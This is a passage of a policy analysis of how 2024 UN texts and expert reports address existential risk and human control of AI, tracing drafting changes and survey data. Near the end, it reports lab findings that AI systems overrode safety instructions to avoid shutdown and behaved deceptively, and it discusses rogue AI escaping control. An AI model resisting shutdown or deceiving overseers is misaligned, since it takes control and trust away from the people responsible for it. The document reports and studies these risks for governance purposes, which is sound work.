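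By September, states had removed the mention of technology's harms and the condition on its benefits. They had also cut "potentially" and added "rising". The new wording was firmer about existential risk but no longer tied it to technology. The published record doesn't show who asked for either change, and the drafters may simply have been shortening a long list.

Leaders return to technology in the Pact's third chapter. In paragraph 50 they accept that they must manage its potential risks, in particular the ways it can deepen inequality and discrimination and harm human rights and development. In paragraph 51 they describe AI as an enabler of sustainable development, and say they are determined to "manage the risks" and have annexed the Compact "in this regard".

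A government could use these paragraphs to argue that the two texts are connected. Leaders said that human choices cause many existential risks, and building advanced AI is such a choice. They also promised to manage the risks of AI and pointed to the Compact. The words "in particular" leave the list in paragraph 50 open. But every example on that list concerns inequality, rights or development, so another government could reply, with at least as much support in the text, that those are the risks leaders meant.

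Two other passages in the Pact are broad enough to cover an AI disaster. In Action 54, leaders define "complex global shocks" as events with severe consequences for a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. They ask the Secretary-General only to consider how the UN could respond better to such shocks, and no response would be possible after human extinction.

In Action 13, on the root causes of conflict, leaders decide to uphold human rights, partly "by addressing the challenges to the survival, livelihood and dignity of all people". The wording comes from "human security", a policy idea that the Assembly described in nearly the same terms in 2012 and that usually concerns poverty, violence and displacement. Taken literally, the phrase also covers extinction, but governments that accepted it in 2024 had little reason to think of anything beyond those usual subjects.

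### What human oversight is for

In the Compact's third paragraph, leaders recognize that emerging technologies bring new possibilities and new risks for humanity. They also "recognize the need" to find and reduce these risks and to keep technology under "human oversight", which should "advance sustainable development" and help people enjoy their human rights in full.

The first sentence is the broadest statement about danger in any of the UN's civilian AI texts of 2024. A risk "for humanity" could be a risk to its existence, and leaders admit that they don't yet know all the risks. Resolution 78/265 lists specific harms that all result from improper or malicious conduct, while the Compact's sentence covers risks whether or not anyone has behaved badly.

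The second sentence narrows the response by tying human oversight to development and rights. Leaders do not say that oversight is valuable because people should remain in charge. The qualification could even be used against oversight. If a regulator held back a profitable AI system because nobody could reliably correct it, the company could complain that this kind of oversight did not "advance sustainable development". The regulator could answer that safety is part of development, but paragraph 3 does not support that answer.

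The verb is weak as well, because leaders could "recognize the need" for oversight without promising to provide any.

Paragraph 4 limits the Compact to the "non-military domain". The Pact's opening has no such limit, so the leaders' statement on existential risks covers both weapons and civilian technology. But they split their response, addressing military AI in Action 27 of the Pact and civilian AI in the Compact. An AI system that began as a commercial product and later gained control of weapons would fall partly under each.

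The Compact's principles mention human oversight again. In paragraph 8(i), leaders promise that their cooperation will advance a "responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach" to a technology's whole life cycle, "with effective human oversight". The paragraph lists the same eleven stages of that cycle as resolution 78/265.

This principle is broader than paragraph 6(k) of that resolution, which covers AI systems that make or support decisions affecting end-users. Under 8(i), people would also oversee design, development and testing. A government could reasonably cite 8(i) to argue that companies should not let AI systems build their own successors without effective human supervision. Unsupervised development of this kind is one of the more likely ways for people to lose control of AI, and it would happen before there were any end-users to protect. However, leaders included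 this wording only as one of the "principles" that guide their cooperation, and they did not say how to judge whether oversight is "effective".

### "For the benefit of humanity"

Objective 5 (paragraphs 50 to 63) covers AI under the heading "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". In paragraph 9, leaders make a strong commitment to pursue "meaningful and measurable actions" towards all their objectives, including this one.

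Leaders commit to better international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity", and the following paragraphs indicate what sort of benefit they had in mind. In paragraph 51 they see an urgent need to assess and address the effects of AI on sustainable development and on the "well-being and rights of individuals". Paragraph 53 covers languages, local data, jobs and the environment. Paragraphs 60 to 63 are about building AI capacity, especially in developing countries.

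Extinction would defeat the objective of benefiting humanity. But the objective only assumes that humanity will survive, as any development programme does, and does not promise to protect it. The phrase offers even less support for human control, because people could benefit a great deal from AI systems that made all the important decisions for them.

A sentence in paragraph 53 is more promising: "We will govern artificial intelligence in the public interest". Governments could not keep this promise if AI systems had escaped their control, so it might imply a commitment to maintain that control. Similarly, leaders undertake in paragraph 55(c) to help countries govern AI systems and "direct them" towards sustainable development, which requires AI systems that people can direct.

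To "govern" AI in this sense is to make and enforce rules for it, as governments do for banks, airports and fisheries. Leaders probably took for granted that they would always be able to do this. But an official could hand most of the rule-making to an AI system and maintain that the government was still governing AI through it. A commitment to human control would have to rule that out, and paragraph 53 doesn't do so before moving on to cultural diversity.

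Leaders mention human oversight for the third and last time in paragraph 55(d), where they commit to promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, in line with international law. The commitment begins "We will", which is firmer than the wording of resolution 78/265, where the Assembly only encourages states to promote oversight. But leaders still promise only to promote oversight, so a government could keep the promise by publishing guidance that companies then ignored.

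### How the wording changed

Sweden and Zambia, which led the talks, issued a zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 1 April, revision 1 on 15 May and revision 2 on 26 June. On 11 July they put revision 3 under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline.

The table follows the wording most relevant to survival and control. "Same" means the same as in the column to the left.

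| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New risks for humanity" | In the objective on AI | In paragraph 3 | Same | Same | Same |
| Leaders' stance on risks in the opening | "Committed to anticipate and mitigate" | "Shared responsibility to anticipate and mitigate" | "Need to identify and mitigate" | Same | Same |
| Human oversight | Absent | In principle 8(i) | Also in paragraph 3 and the AI objective | Same | Same |
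| Aims attached to that stance on risks | None | "Humans and their development at the centre"; human rights | Sustainable development "at the centre"; human rights | "Advance sustainable development" and human rights | Same |
| Effects of AI to assess | On "all societies and individuals" | Same | On sustainable development and individuals' wellbeing and rights | Same | Same |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | "Commit to adhere to" | One of the "voluntary instruments" to respect | "Taking into account" | Same | Same |
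| Reports by the scientific panel | Every six months, with early warning | No interval or early warning | Annual | Not mentioned | Same |
| AI safety standards among states' own tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Non-military limit | On AI safety standards only | None | In four separate passages | On the whole Compact | Same |

The zero draft's objective on AI opened with the sentence on new risks. Six paragraphs later, states would have committed to a scientific panel that reported every six months and, "as necessary", provided early warning. A reader could infer that some of the dangers were unknown, so experts would watch for them and warn about them.

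Revision 1 broke this connection. It moved the sentence on risks to the opening, where more people would read it, but there the sentence refers to "emerging technologies" in general. The panel lost its early warning function and its six-monthly timetable. Revision 2 restored annual reports, and revision 3 removed them again. Principle 8(m) of the final text keeps some of the original idea by requiring cooperation to be capable of "identifying, anticipating, assessing, monitoring and adapting to" emerging technologies, but it doesn't assign this work to anyone or set a deadline.

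Revision 1 still called for governing technology so as to put "humans and their development at the centre". Revision 2 replaced governing with human oversight, and humans at the centre with sustainable development. States gained a more specific safeguard but lost a broader statement of whom technology is for. The change was probably an improvement overall, since "human oversight" at least describes something people can do, but the older wording was closer to the question of who should decide humankind's future.

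The narrowing of what states should assess matters because loss of human control is a harm to societies as a whole. It could happen without violating any individual's rights in a way that a court would recognize. In the first two drafts, states agreed to look at AI's effects on "all societies", which would have covered this harm. From revision 2 onwards, an assessor would have to treat loss of control as a problem of development or individual wellbeing.

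Later drafts also contained fewer references to safety. The zero draft included an annual dialogue with experts from government AI safety institutes, which several countries had begun to set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. The dialogue would have promoted safety standards that came out of AI safety summits, a direct link to the one intergovernmental process that had warned of "issues of control". Revision 1 replaced the dialogue with a contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance, and revision 2 replaced that group with a dialogue about AI governance in general. The Compact's remaining mention of AI safety standards is in paragraph 58, where leaders call on standards organisations to develop them.

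No version of the Compact contains "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "survival" or "human control". The zero draft uses the word "control" once, about people's control of their personal data, and revision 1 replaced it with "consent". The Compact therefore never had a human-continuity commitment for states to cut during the talks, but they did weaken several provisions that might have supported one.

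### UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI

The change from "adhere to" to "taking into account" matters because UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the agency's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is more specific about human control than the Compact is.

According to paragraph 36, people may sometimes rely on AI systems because the systems work better, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts" remains with people, who as a rule should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Under paragraph 26, a human should make the final determination when a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Oversight under paragraph 35 includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. Paragraph 68 advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality.

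Together these paragraphs come closer to a commitment to human control than anything in the Compact. The words "in limited contexts" imply that people should not cede control in general. Paragraph 26 also supports an argument about humankind's future, because handing that future to AI would be about as irreversible as a decision can be. The rule resembles the idea in resolution 80/23 of reserving nuclear command decisions for humans, but it applies to civilian life.

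The paragraphs deal mostly with responsibility, requiring that someone always answer for what an AI system does. They would not prevent a society from giving up control in one limited context after another until it had little left. They address human survival only in the case of individual life-and-death decisions.

Under the zero draft, heads of state would have committed to adhere to all of this. The effect would have been political, since UNESCO's members recommend the text to one another "on a voluntary basis" and its main verb is "should". But a government that let AI take irreversible decisions without human approval would still have broken its leader's word. Under the final text, the same government only has to take the Recommendation into account, and can then reject it. Paragraph 52 also cites the Recommendation only as one example of "other relevant frameworks".

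The drafts do not show who objected to "adhere to". The United States may have, because it did not rejoin UNESCO until 2023 and so took no part in adopting the Recommendation in 2021. Other governments may have disliked turning any voluntary text into a promise. Revision 1 calls the Recommendation a "voluntary" instrument, which fits both explanations.

### Who asked for which changes

The co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April, and governments held their first reading on 12 April and on 2 and 3 May, as scheduled in IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). The 15 May draft no longer included early warning or the commitment to adhere to UNESCO's Recommendation. Delegations therefore probably objected to them during the first reading or in comments around that time, but the drafts do not show which countries sought the changes.

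Published reactions deal mainly with other subjects. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, welcomed the zero draft as a "comprehensive roadmap", according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Zero Draft* (2024). Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, praised the decision to make human rights a principle for the whole Compact in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024).

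Some requests match later changes to the text. The Internet Society's *GDC Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) favoured the words "open", "global" and "interoperable" over "universal", "free" and "secure", because the first three describe a single, decentralised internet. Revision 1 replaced "a universal, free and secure Internet" with "an open, global, interoperable and reliable Internet". The organisation also asked states to keep a paragraph on working with "all stakeholders", but in the final text that paragraph refers to governments working with others "within their respective roles and responsibilities".

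ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, complained that the zero draft neglected accountability and wanted a mechanism for holding states to account for their digital conduct. It also noted that the draft offered new expert bodies but no intergovernmental forum. Revision 1 answered the complaint about forums by adding the contact group of government officials, but states did not create an accountability mechanism. Matching wording doesn't prove that a particular submission caused a change, because several delegations may have asked for the same thing.

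None of these comments proposes wording on human extinction or loss of human control, but other contributors may have done so. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact ‘zero draft’* (2024), a set of slides from the UN's trade and development body, reports more than 400 contributions to an open call in 2023, on behalf of over 6,000 entities. Delegations also made many of their proposals in closed talks. No such wording appears in the zero draft or any later version.

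The co-facilitators told delegations that they wanted a concise, action-oriented text with few descriptive references to other initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. This can't fully explain why they left out a sentence on human control, because they found room in the zero draft for a minimum internet speed of 10 megabits per second and for the price of broadband as a share of income.

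A better explanation for the cuts to the scientific panel may be that governments disagreed about the UN's role in governing AI. States described this role as "central" in the zero draft, "vital" in revision 1, "critical" in revision 2 and "important" in revision 3. Over the same period they dropped a proposed AI fund, which had a target of US$100 million in the first two drafts. A body that issued warnings every six months would have given the UN a prominent voice on AI. Governments that wanted to limit that voice could have opposed the warnings whatever they thought about the danger of extinction. The drafts give no reasons for the changes, so this explanation is an inference from their pattern.

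Talks continued after revision 3. More than ten states broke silence on the Compact (formally objected to the draft) before the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). But the final text matches revision 3 on the points in the table, so their objections neither strengthened nor weakened its position on human control.

### The four questions

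The first question is whether a text names the danger, and the Pact and the Compact each do so only in part. In the Pact's opening, leaders refer to existential risks without mentioning AI. In the Compact, they discuss AI but describe the danger only as "new risks for humanity". A reader could infer from the two texts together that AI poses an existential risk, but no government has to accept that inference.

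The second question is what states want to protect. In the first line of the Pact, leaders say they have gathered "to protect the needs and interests of present and future generations", and they go on to speak of a brighter future "for all of humanity". Protecting the interests of future generations requires that those generations exist, but the Pact's wording is weaker than Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 declaration, which protects the perpetuation of humankind itself. In the Compact, states seek to protect sustainable development, human rights and the wellbeing of individuals. Neither the opening of the Pact nor the Compact mentions people's power to decide humankind's future.

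The Pact's strongest general promise is in paragraph 4, where leaders "resolve" to set themselves on the path to a brighter future. They link this promise to "the actions we take today", which paragraph 16 numbers at 56, so it goes little further than those actions. In Action 25, leaders promise to take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war, but no action makes a similar promise about AI. The Compact's nearest equivalents are its promises to govern AI in the public interest and to promote robust human oversight.

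The Compact does best on the fourth question, follow-up. Leaders commit to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and provide for a review of the whole text. The panel's job includes assessing risks, and nothing in paragraph 56 prevents it from studying extinction or loss of control. But if its experts found that either danger was growing, they could not point to a promise in the Compact that governments were breaking.

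## The Advisory Body's report, Governing AI for Humanity

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), written by the 39 experts on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, came out on 19 September, three days before leaders adopted the Compact. It uses the word "extinction" twice, both times to describe other people's fears. The word does not appear in the Compact or in either of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on civilian AI.

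These experts had more freedom than diplomats. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the Advisory Body in October 2023 and chose its members from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries, according to the press release that accompanied the report. James Manyika, a Google executive, was one of its two co-chairs. The members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for exposing racist and sexist material in AI training data.

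The members describe the report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point, whereas states have to agree on every sentence of a consensus text.

Governments made no commitments in the report, so it cannot contain one on human continuity, whatever its wording. It is useful as evidence of what a varied group of experts was willing to tell governments in 2024, and for its proposals, two of which (a scientific panel and a global dialogue) also appear in the Compact.

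### What the experts wrote about extinction and control

In paragraph lxiv of the executive summary, the experts write that some people they met during their consultations expected boundless good from ever cheaper and more helpful AI, while others were "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote to "extinction" links to the Center for AI Safety's statement. In the next paragraph, the experts write that they don't know which future is more likely and that they will focus on "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science and grounded in fact".

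*Governing AI for Humanity* went a little further than the states had. It mentions extinction as a fear that some people hold, in the same list as unemployment, and does not estimate its likelihood. Its description of the near-term focus also implies that longer-term risks have less basis in science and fact. The report gives no argument for this substantial claim.

In paragraph viii, the Advisory Body itself says that no one understands AI's inner workings "enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". It presents this as a reason for global governance, because decisions about such systems would have effects across borders.

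This statement is about particular systems, not humankind's control of its future, but it is relevant to what states had promised. Resolution 78/265 includes "reliable" and "explainable" in its definition of trustworthy AI, and in the Compact leaders promised to promote "robust human oversight". If the experts were right, the most advanced systems of 2024 were not fully reliable or explainable, and a person overseeing one could catch some of its errors but could not be sure of controlling it.

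The experts were also blunter than states about weapons. They wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline governments have missed.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The Advisory Body calls a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". It sorts risks by who or what could suffer harm, so that policymakers ask who is at risk, where, and who should answer for it. There are four groups:

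- **Individuals:** manipulation, loss of autonomy, threats to health and safety, unfair trials, and lost chances in education, work and housing.
- **Politics and society:** discrimination, conflict, disinformation, and damage to elections, the rule of law and shared values.
- **Economy:** concentrated power, dependence on technology, too much or too little use of AI, and unstable financial systems and infrastructure.
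- **Environment:** excessive use of energy, water and minerals.

The list has no row for humankind as a whole. Aspects of a loss of human control appear under different headings, including "loss of human autonomy" under individuals and "technological dependency" under the economy. A gradual handover of decisions to AI would involve many of these entries at once, but a government using the list might assign each to a different ministry. The entry closest to human survival is AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems, which the experts place under the health and safety of individuals.

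The method partly explains this gap. Asking who is vulnerable works well for children or marginalised communities, who are more exposed than other people, but badly for a danger that threatens everyone. The experts also meant to consider "the commons", the things that people share, and could have included humankind's future there. They describe their framework as open-ended, so a government could still add it.

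*Governing AI for Humanity* also criticises existing rules on AI for "prioritizing risks to individuals, rather than society as a whole". The criticism appears in a discussion of personalised AI, which some members of the Advisory Body feared could leave people isolated and with less agency. The same criticism applies to the Compact, from which states dropped the early drafts' reference to AI's effects on "all societies".

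### The interim report of December 2023

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had been more direct nine months earlier. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), records concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility of "an existential threat to humanity". It adds that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats.

Later in the interim report, the Advisory Body writes that nobody can rule out "rogue AI escaping control". It concludes that the world needs to be able to monitor, report and respond rapidly to such dangers. Its table of possible international functions includes an emergency response with "off-switches", which it expected to take more than 36 months to set up. Unlike any of the states' civilian AI texts of 2024, the interim report both names loss of control as a danger and proposes a measure against it.

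The experts also borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental policy. It holds that uncertainty about a risk is no excuse for doing nothing. They warned that uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis".

*Governing AI for Humanity* also proposes to judge AI governance by whether it leads to "human augmentation rather than human replacement or alienation". "Replacement" here probably means the replacement of workers rather than of humanity, because the surrounding sentences are about cheap labour, artistic work and skills.

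Much of this is missing from the final report. It does not use the word "existential" or mention rogue AI or off-switches, and the precautionary principle remains only in a footnote about international law. But the experts write that the final report "reaffirms" the interim report's findings on risks and challenges. Existential threats therefore arguably remain part of their view, though a minister who read only the final report would not know that.

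The experts don't explain the change, but their consultations may have contributed to it. Between the two reports, they held 18 in-depth discussions with more than 500 participants on subjects such as education, children, agriculture, gender, data and weapons. None was devoted to loss of control or extinction. According to the experts' summary of the feedback, people mainly wanted more on human rights, accountability and data.

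### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body also commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. From 13 to 25 May 2024, the office of the UN's technology envoy asked AI experts how concerned they were that various harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. It received 348 responses from people in 68 countries.

The table shows the percentage who were "concerned" or "very concerned" about a selection of the 14 harms on the list.

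| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
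| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The survey did not list extinction, but it included loss of human control over autonomous AI agents under "unintended autonomous actions". That item also covered deceptive or manipulative behaviour by the agents, but not autonomous weapons. Of those who answered, 16 per cent were very concerned, 26 per cent concerned, 26 per cent "somewhat concerned" and 14 per cent not concerned at all. The survey's annex gives average concern on a scale from 1 to 5 as 2.95 for respondents from the UN's Western group of countries and 3.28 for everyone else.

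The question covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so the answers are useful for deciding what needed attention in that period but are little help in judging later dangers. A researcher certain that people would lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The survey also did not cover how severe or reversible each harm would be. Governments might sensibly spend more on preventing an irreversible disaster that worries 42 per cent of experts than on preventing a recoverable harm that worries 78 per cent.

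A survey that covers a longer period can produce a different list of risks. IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI frontier tech as top risks in 2025 2031* describes a later survey of global risks that extends to 2050. It lists AI and other frontier technology for the years up to 2031, a new pandemic for 2032 to 2039 and an event in space for the 2040s.

The choice of respondents is another limitation. The envoy's office invited people from its own networks and the Advisory Body's, including participants in the in-depth discussions, and then added people whom early respondents recommended. Few specialists in loss of control may have been included, since none of those discussions was about that subject. Half the respondents were from the Western group, and 127 of the 348 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. The percentages can't safely be generalized from this group to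 AI experts as a whole.

By 2026 the evidence on loss of control was stronger. In July the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, according to the UN (2026). He said that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to our species". Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported the Panel's findings that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI under control are lacking, and that AI systems had overridden their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Such tests show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur outside the laboratory, and Bengio's statement does not estimate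 how likely catastrophic harm is. The UN nevertheless now presents loss of control to the general public as a standard risk of AI, listing it alongside disinformation and online abuse in a UN News explainer (2026).

### The seven recommendations

The experts wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Their seven recommendations are therefore modest, and most are about sharing knowledge or resources.

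| Recommendation | Main task | Possible use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report on AI every year, and on new risks as they emerge | Early warning |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year | Voluntary reports of incidents too big for a state to handle |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for AI | Common ways to test systems |
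| Capacity development network | Share training, data and computing power | Officials able to judge AI systems |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data and testing tools in countries that lack them | Wider safety testing |
| Global data framework | Agree principles for AI training data | Little |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six | Early work on risk thresholds |

None of these bodies could inspect an AI company or stop it from building a dangerous system. The scientific panel comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it could report on a new risk without waiting for its annual report. But most of its regular publications would be about opportunities. It would publish one report a year on both opportunities and risks, and a digest every three months on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals.

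In its list of possible first-year tasks for the AI office, the Advisory Body made a more promising suggestion, that "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" be an early priority for the policy dialogue. A risk threshold is a level of danger or capability at which a company or regulator has agreed in advance to act. If governments agreed on thresholds for loss of control, they would have to decide in advance how to respond when a system reached one.

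The report's strongest wording on control is in a footnote, where the experts suggest only that the dialogue could debate "prohibitions on the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems". Such a prohibition would come close to a control commitment, and because it covers development, it would apply before anyone released a system. It would not prevent people from gradually handing their decisions to AI systems that remained controllable.

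### When stronger powers would be justified

Guterres had invited the experts to recommend the functions, form and timelines of a new international AI agency, but they decided not to. They wrote that their consultations had not established a case for an agency with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The second reason is political, so new evidence alone might not be enough to get an agency created.

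They did describe what would change the calculation. States might need a stronger institution if AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". The experts give three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the use of AI systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they say was not present in the AI systems of 2024.

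The first and third of these are the closest the UN's experts came in 2024 to saying when loss of control would require international action. The first requires only the prospect of an uncontrollable system. One could argue that the world has already reached this threshold, since the Scientific Panel found in 2026 that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. A government could disagree just as easily, because the experts did not define "uncontrollable" or say how likely such a system would have to be.

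*Governing AI for Humanity* also leaves unclear who would watch for these signs. It suggests that the scientific panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests, which the report earlier reserved for development goals. Member states would decide whether to begin a formal process.

The timing is a more serious problem. The experts themselves warn that if governments act only once a threat has appeared, they may act too late. They estimated in their interim report that international enforcement would take more than three years to set up, and one of their own examples took much longer. Governments first limited chemical weapons in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 but did not agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993. If governments waited for signs of superintelligence before they began to create an AI agency, it might not exist when they needed it.

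An agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The Advisory Body looked at several existing organizations as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. The Advisory Body points out that this bargain would be harder to copy for AI, because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, most of them under state control, while private companies hold much of the most powerful AI. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 against money laundering, has no treaty and relies on countries reviewing one another and on those that fall short losing reputation.

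The closest precedent for dealing with loss of control over AI may be the 1975 limits on gene-splicing research, which the experts mention only briefly. These limits tied the required containment to each experiment's estimated risk, and essentially ruled out some high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment. Under this approach, researchers must show that they can contain a danger before they create it. Applied strictly to AI, it would probably halt much of the most advanced work, since according to Bengio, science cannot guarantee containment.

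### The dispute over extinction and present harms

The experts had noted in their interim report a debate about whether AI governance should focus on "present day or potential future harms". They largely chose present-day harms by limiting the final report to the near term.

Many researchers who study discrimination and surveillance hold that talk of extinction distracts governments from people whom AI is already hurting. Few officials understand AI well, and time spent on superintelligence leaves them less time for problems such as a biased system for welfare payments. Critics also suspect the motives of companies that warn about extinction, because such warnings advertise how powerful their products are and can provide an excuse for secrecy. The Advisory Body similarly observed in its final report that companies often cite "AI safety" as a reason not to disclose details of their systems.

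Poorer countries may also object that extinction is a rich country's worry, and that rules to prevent it would keep advanced AI in the hands of those who already have it. That suspicion is reasonable for a government that had no part in setting the agenda. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. It concluded that the leading initiatives paid too little attention to subjects that matter in the regions they left out, such as access to computing power, discrimination and AI in armed conflict.

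In the Pulse Check, respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than Western respondents were, and the gap was one of the largest in the survey. They were also more concerned about most of the other harms, so they may have been more worried about AI in general. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that loss of control is mainly a concern of rich Western countries. Poorer countries would also suffer if humans lost control of AI, without having had any say in the systems that caused the disaster. The experts call it "deeply unfair" when a few developers impose AI's effects on everyone else, and that objection applies at least as much to extinction.

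Those who think leaving out extinction was a serious failure point out that extinction is irreversible. A government can withdraw a biased system and compensate the people it harmed, but nobody could do this after extinction, or perhaps after a complete loss of control. They conclude that governments cannot wait for the usual evidence, which comes from harm that has already happened.

On this view, the experts' method decided the result. They asked about harms over 18 months, looked for measures the UN could take within a year, and then found that the case for a powerful agency "has not been made", although that case rests mainly on what might happen later. Even the UN's public warnings that week were about other dangers. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) quotes Guterres on the implications of unchecked AI for "democracy, peace, and stability".

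Defenders of the near-term focus can reply that governments would have ignored a proposal for a powerful agency. Several of the modest measures would also reduce the danger of losing control. Officials who can test AI systems for bias are better placed to test them for deception, and regular reporting of small incidents could help governments notice a large one. The experts also named uncontrollable AI as a possible reason for stronger powers.

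These replies defend the seven recommendations well but the report's treatment of risk poorly. The experts could have kept every recommendation and still repeated their earlier sentence about an existential threat, added humankind to their list of who is vulnerable, and asked the scientific panel to report each year on the three thresholds. None of this would have taken money or protection from people facing harm today. As it stands, governments that want to keep extinction off the UN's agenda can quote the final report's statement that it focuses on the near term, while those that want it on the agenda have to rely on the interim report, a footnote and a short list of thresholds near the end.

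## What the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations pledges on technology and risk

The Advisory Body limited its final report to the near term. Three days later, governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, which had to look further ahead because it is about people who do not exist yet. In March 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had suggested that states use the Declaration to commit to the continued existence of humanity. They did not take up the suggestion, and the final text does not mention AI, extinction or existential risk.

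### Ten principles, thirteen pledges and nine actions

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) opens with a preamble, followed by ten guiding principles that leaders "will observe", thirteen commitments that they "hereby pledge" to carry out, and nine actions through which they "will implement, institutionalize and monitor" the commitments. Leaders make promises in the declaration, whereas the General Assembly's civilian AI resolutions mostly encouraged states to act.

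Eleven of the Declaration's thirteen pledges deal with long-standing UN subjects such as peace, poverty, gender equality, the environment, migration, education and health. One of the other two is about technology and the other is about population trends. Surasky (2024), in *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, reviewed the twelve pledges in the late May draft and found only one that was both new and wholly about future generations, a promise to promote solidarity and dialogue between generations. The final text includes this as the fourth principle instead of as a pledge.

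### Who future generations are

In the preamble, leaders define future generations as all those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". Surasky calls this the first international definition of the term. The definition excludes children and young people alive today, who often stand in for their descendants in UN texts.

The definition imposes no obligations and assumes that future generations will exist. Three Oxford researchers and the head of an American think tank had warned against this assumption in a policy brief, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that a declaration "should not assume that future generations have the opportunity to live and thrive", and that states should accept a responsibility to ensure that opportunity.

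Elsewhere, leaders speak of the "needs and interests" of future generations, a phrase that occurs eleven times. They never list those needs and interests, so it is unclear whether they include future generations being born at all or having the power to govern themselves.

### Responsible use and "associated risks"

The sixth principle is about the "responsible and ethical use of science, technology and innovation". Leaders say promoting it is necessary for research and digital cooperation to be "open, fair and inclusive", and they also want to narrow technology gaps within and between countries. They don't say who should promote it or who decides what counts as responsible. The aim is to have more technology and share it more fairly, and the sentence doesn't mention future generations. The word "use" also leaves out how companies design and build their systems, which the Compact's principle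 on human oversight does cover.

Leaders promise in the ninth pledge to use the opportunities offered by existing and new technologies and to "mitigate the associated risks" through governance that is meant to be effective, inclusive and fair at every level. The pledge lists three measures: working together to bridge digital divides, building capacity in science and technology, and promoting the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms.

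All three measures are ways to spread technology. Capacity-building might produce better regulators, but none of the three is aimed at a danger from technology itself. The pledge doesn't specify whom the risks threaten or how large they might be. "Mitigate" only means making a risk smaller, so a government could claim to have kept its word by making a dangerous technology slightly less dangerous.

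The pledge is broader in scope than the civilian AI texts. It covers every technology, old or new, and the Declaration, unlike the Compact, is not explicitly limited to the "non-military domain".

### Falling birth rates

In the tenth pledge, leaders promise to strengthen cooperation among states in responding to demographic trends "such as rapid population growth, declining birth rates and ageing populations". States are to take into account the needs and interests of present and future generations, and older people's contributions to development.

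This is the only pledge that touches on population size. It is relevant to human survival because humankind could dwindle over generations without any catastrophe. But leaders don't say whether birth rates should rise or whether any level would be too low, and they list population growth and decline together, so each government remains free to treat either as the problem.

In the first version, the pledge on demographic trends included "safe, orderly and regular migration", and the next version added labour market needs. Birth rates appeared only in the second revision, which moved migration to a separate pledge.

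### Foresight, risk analysis and global shocks

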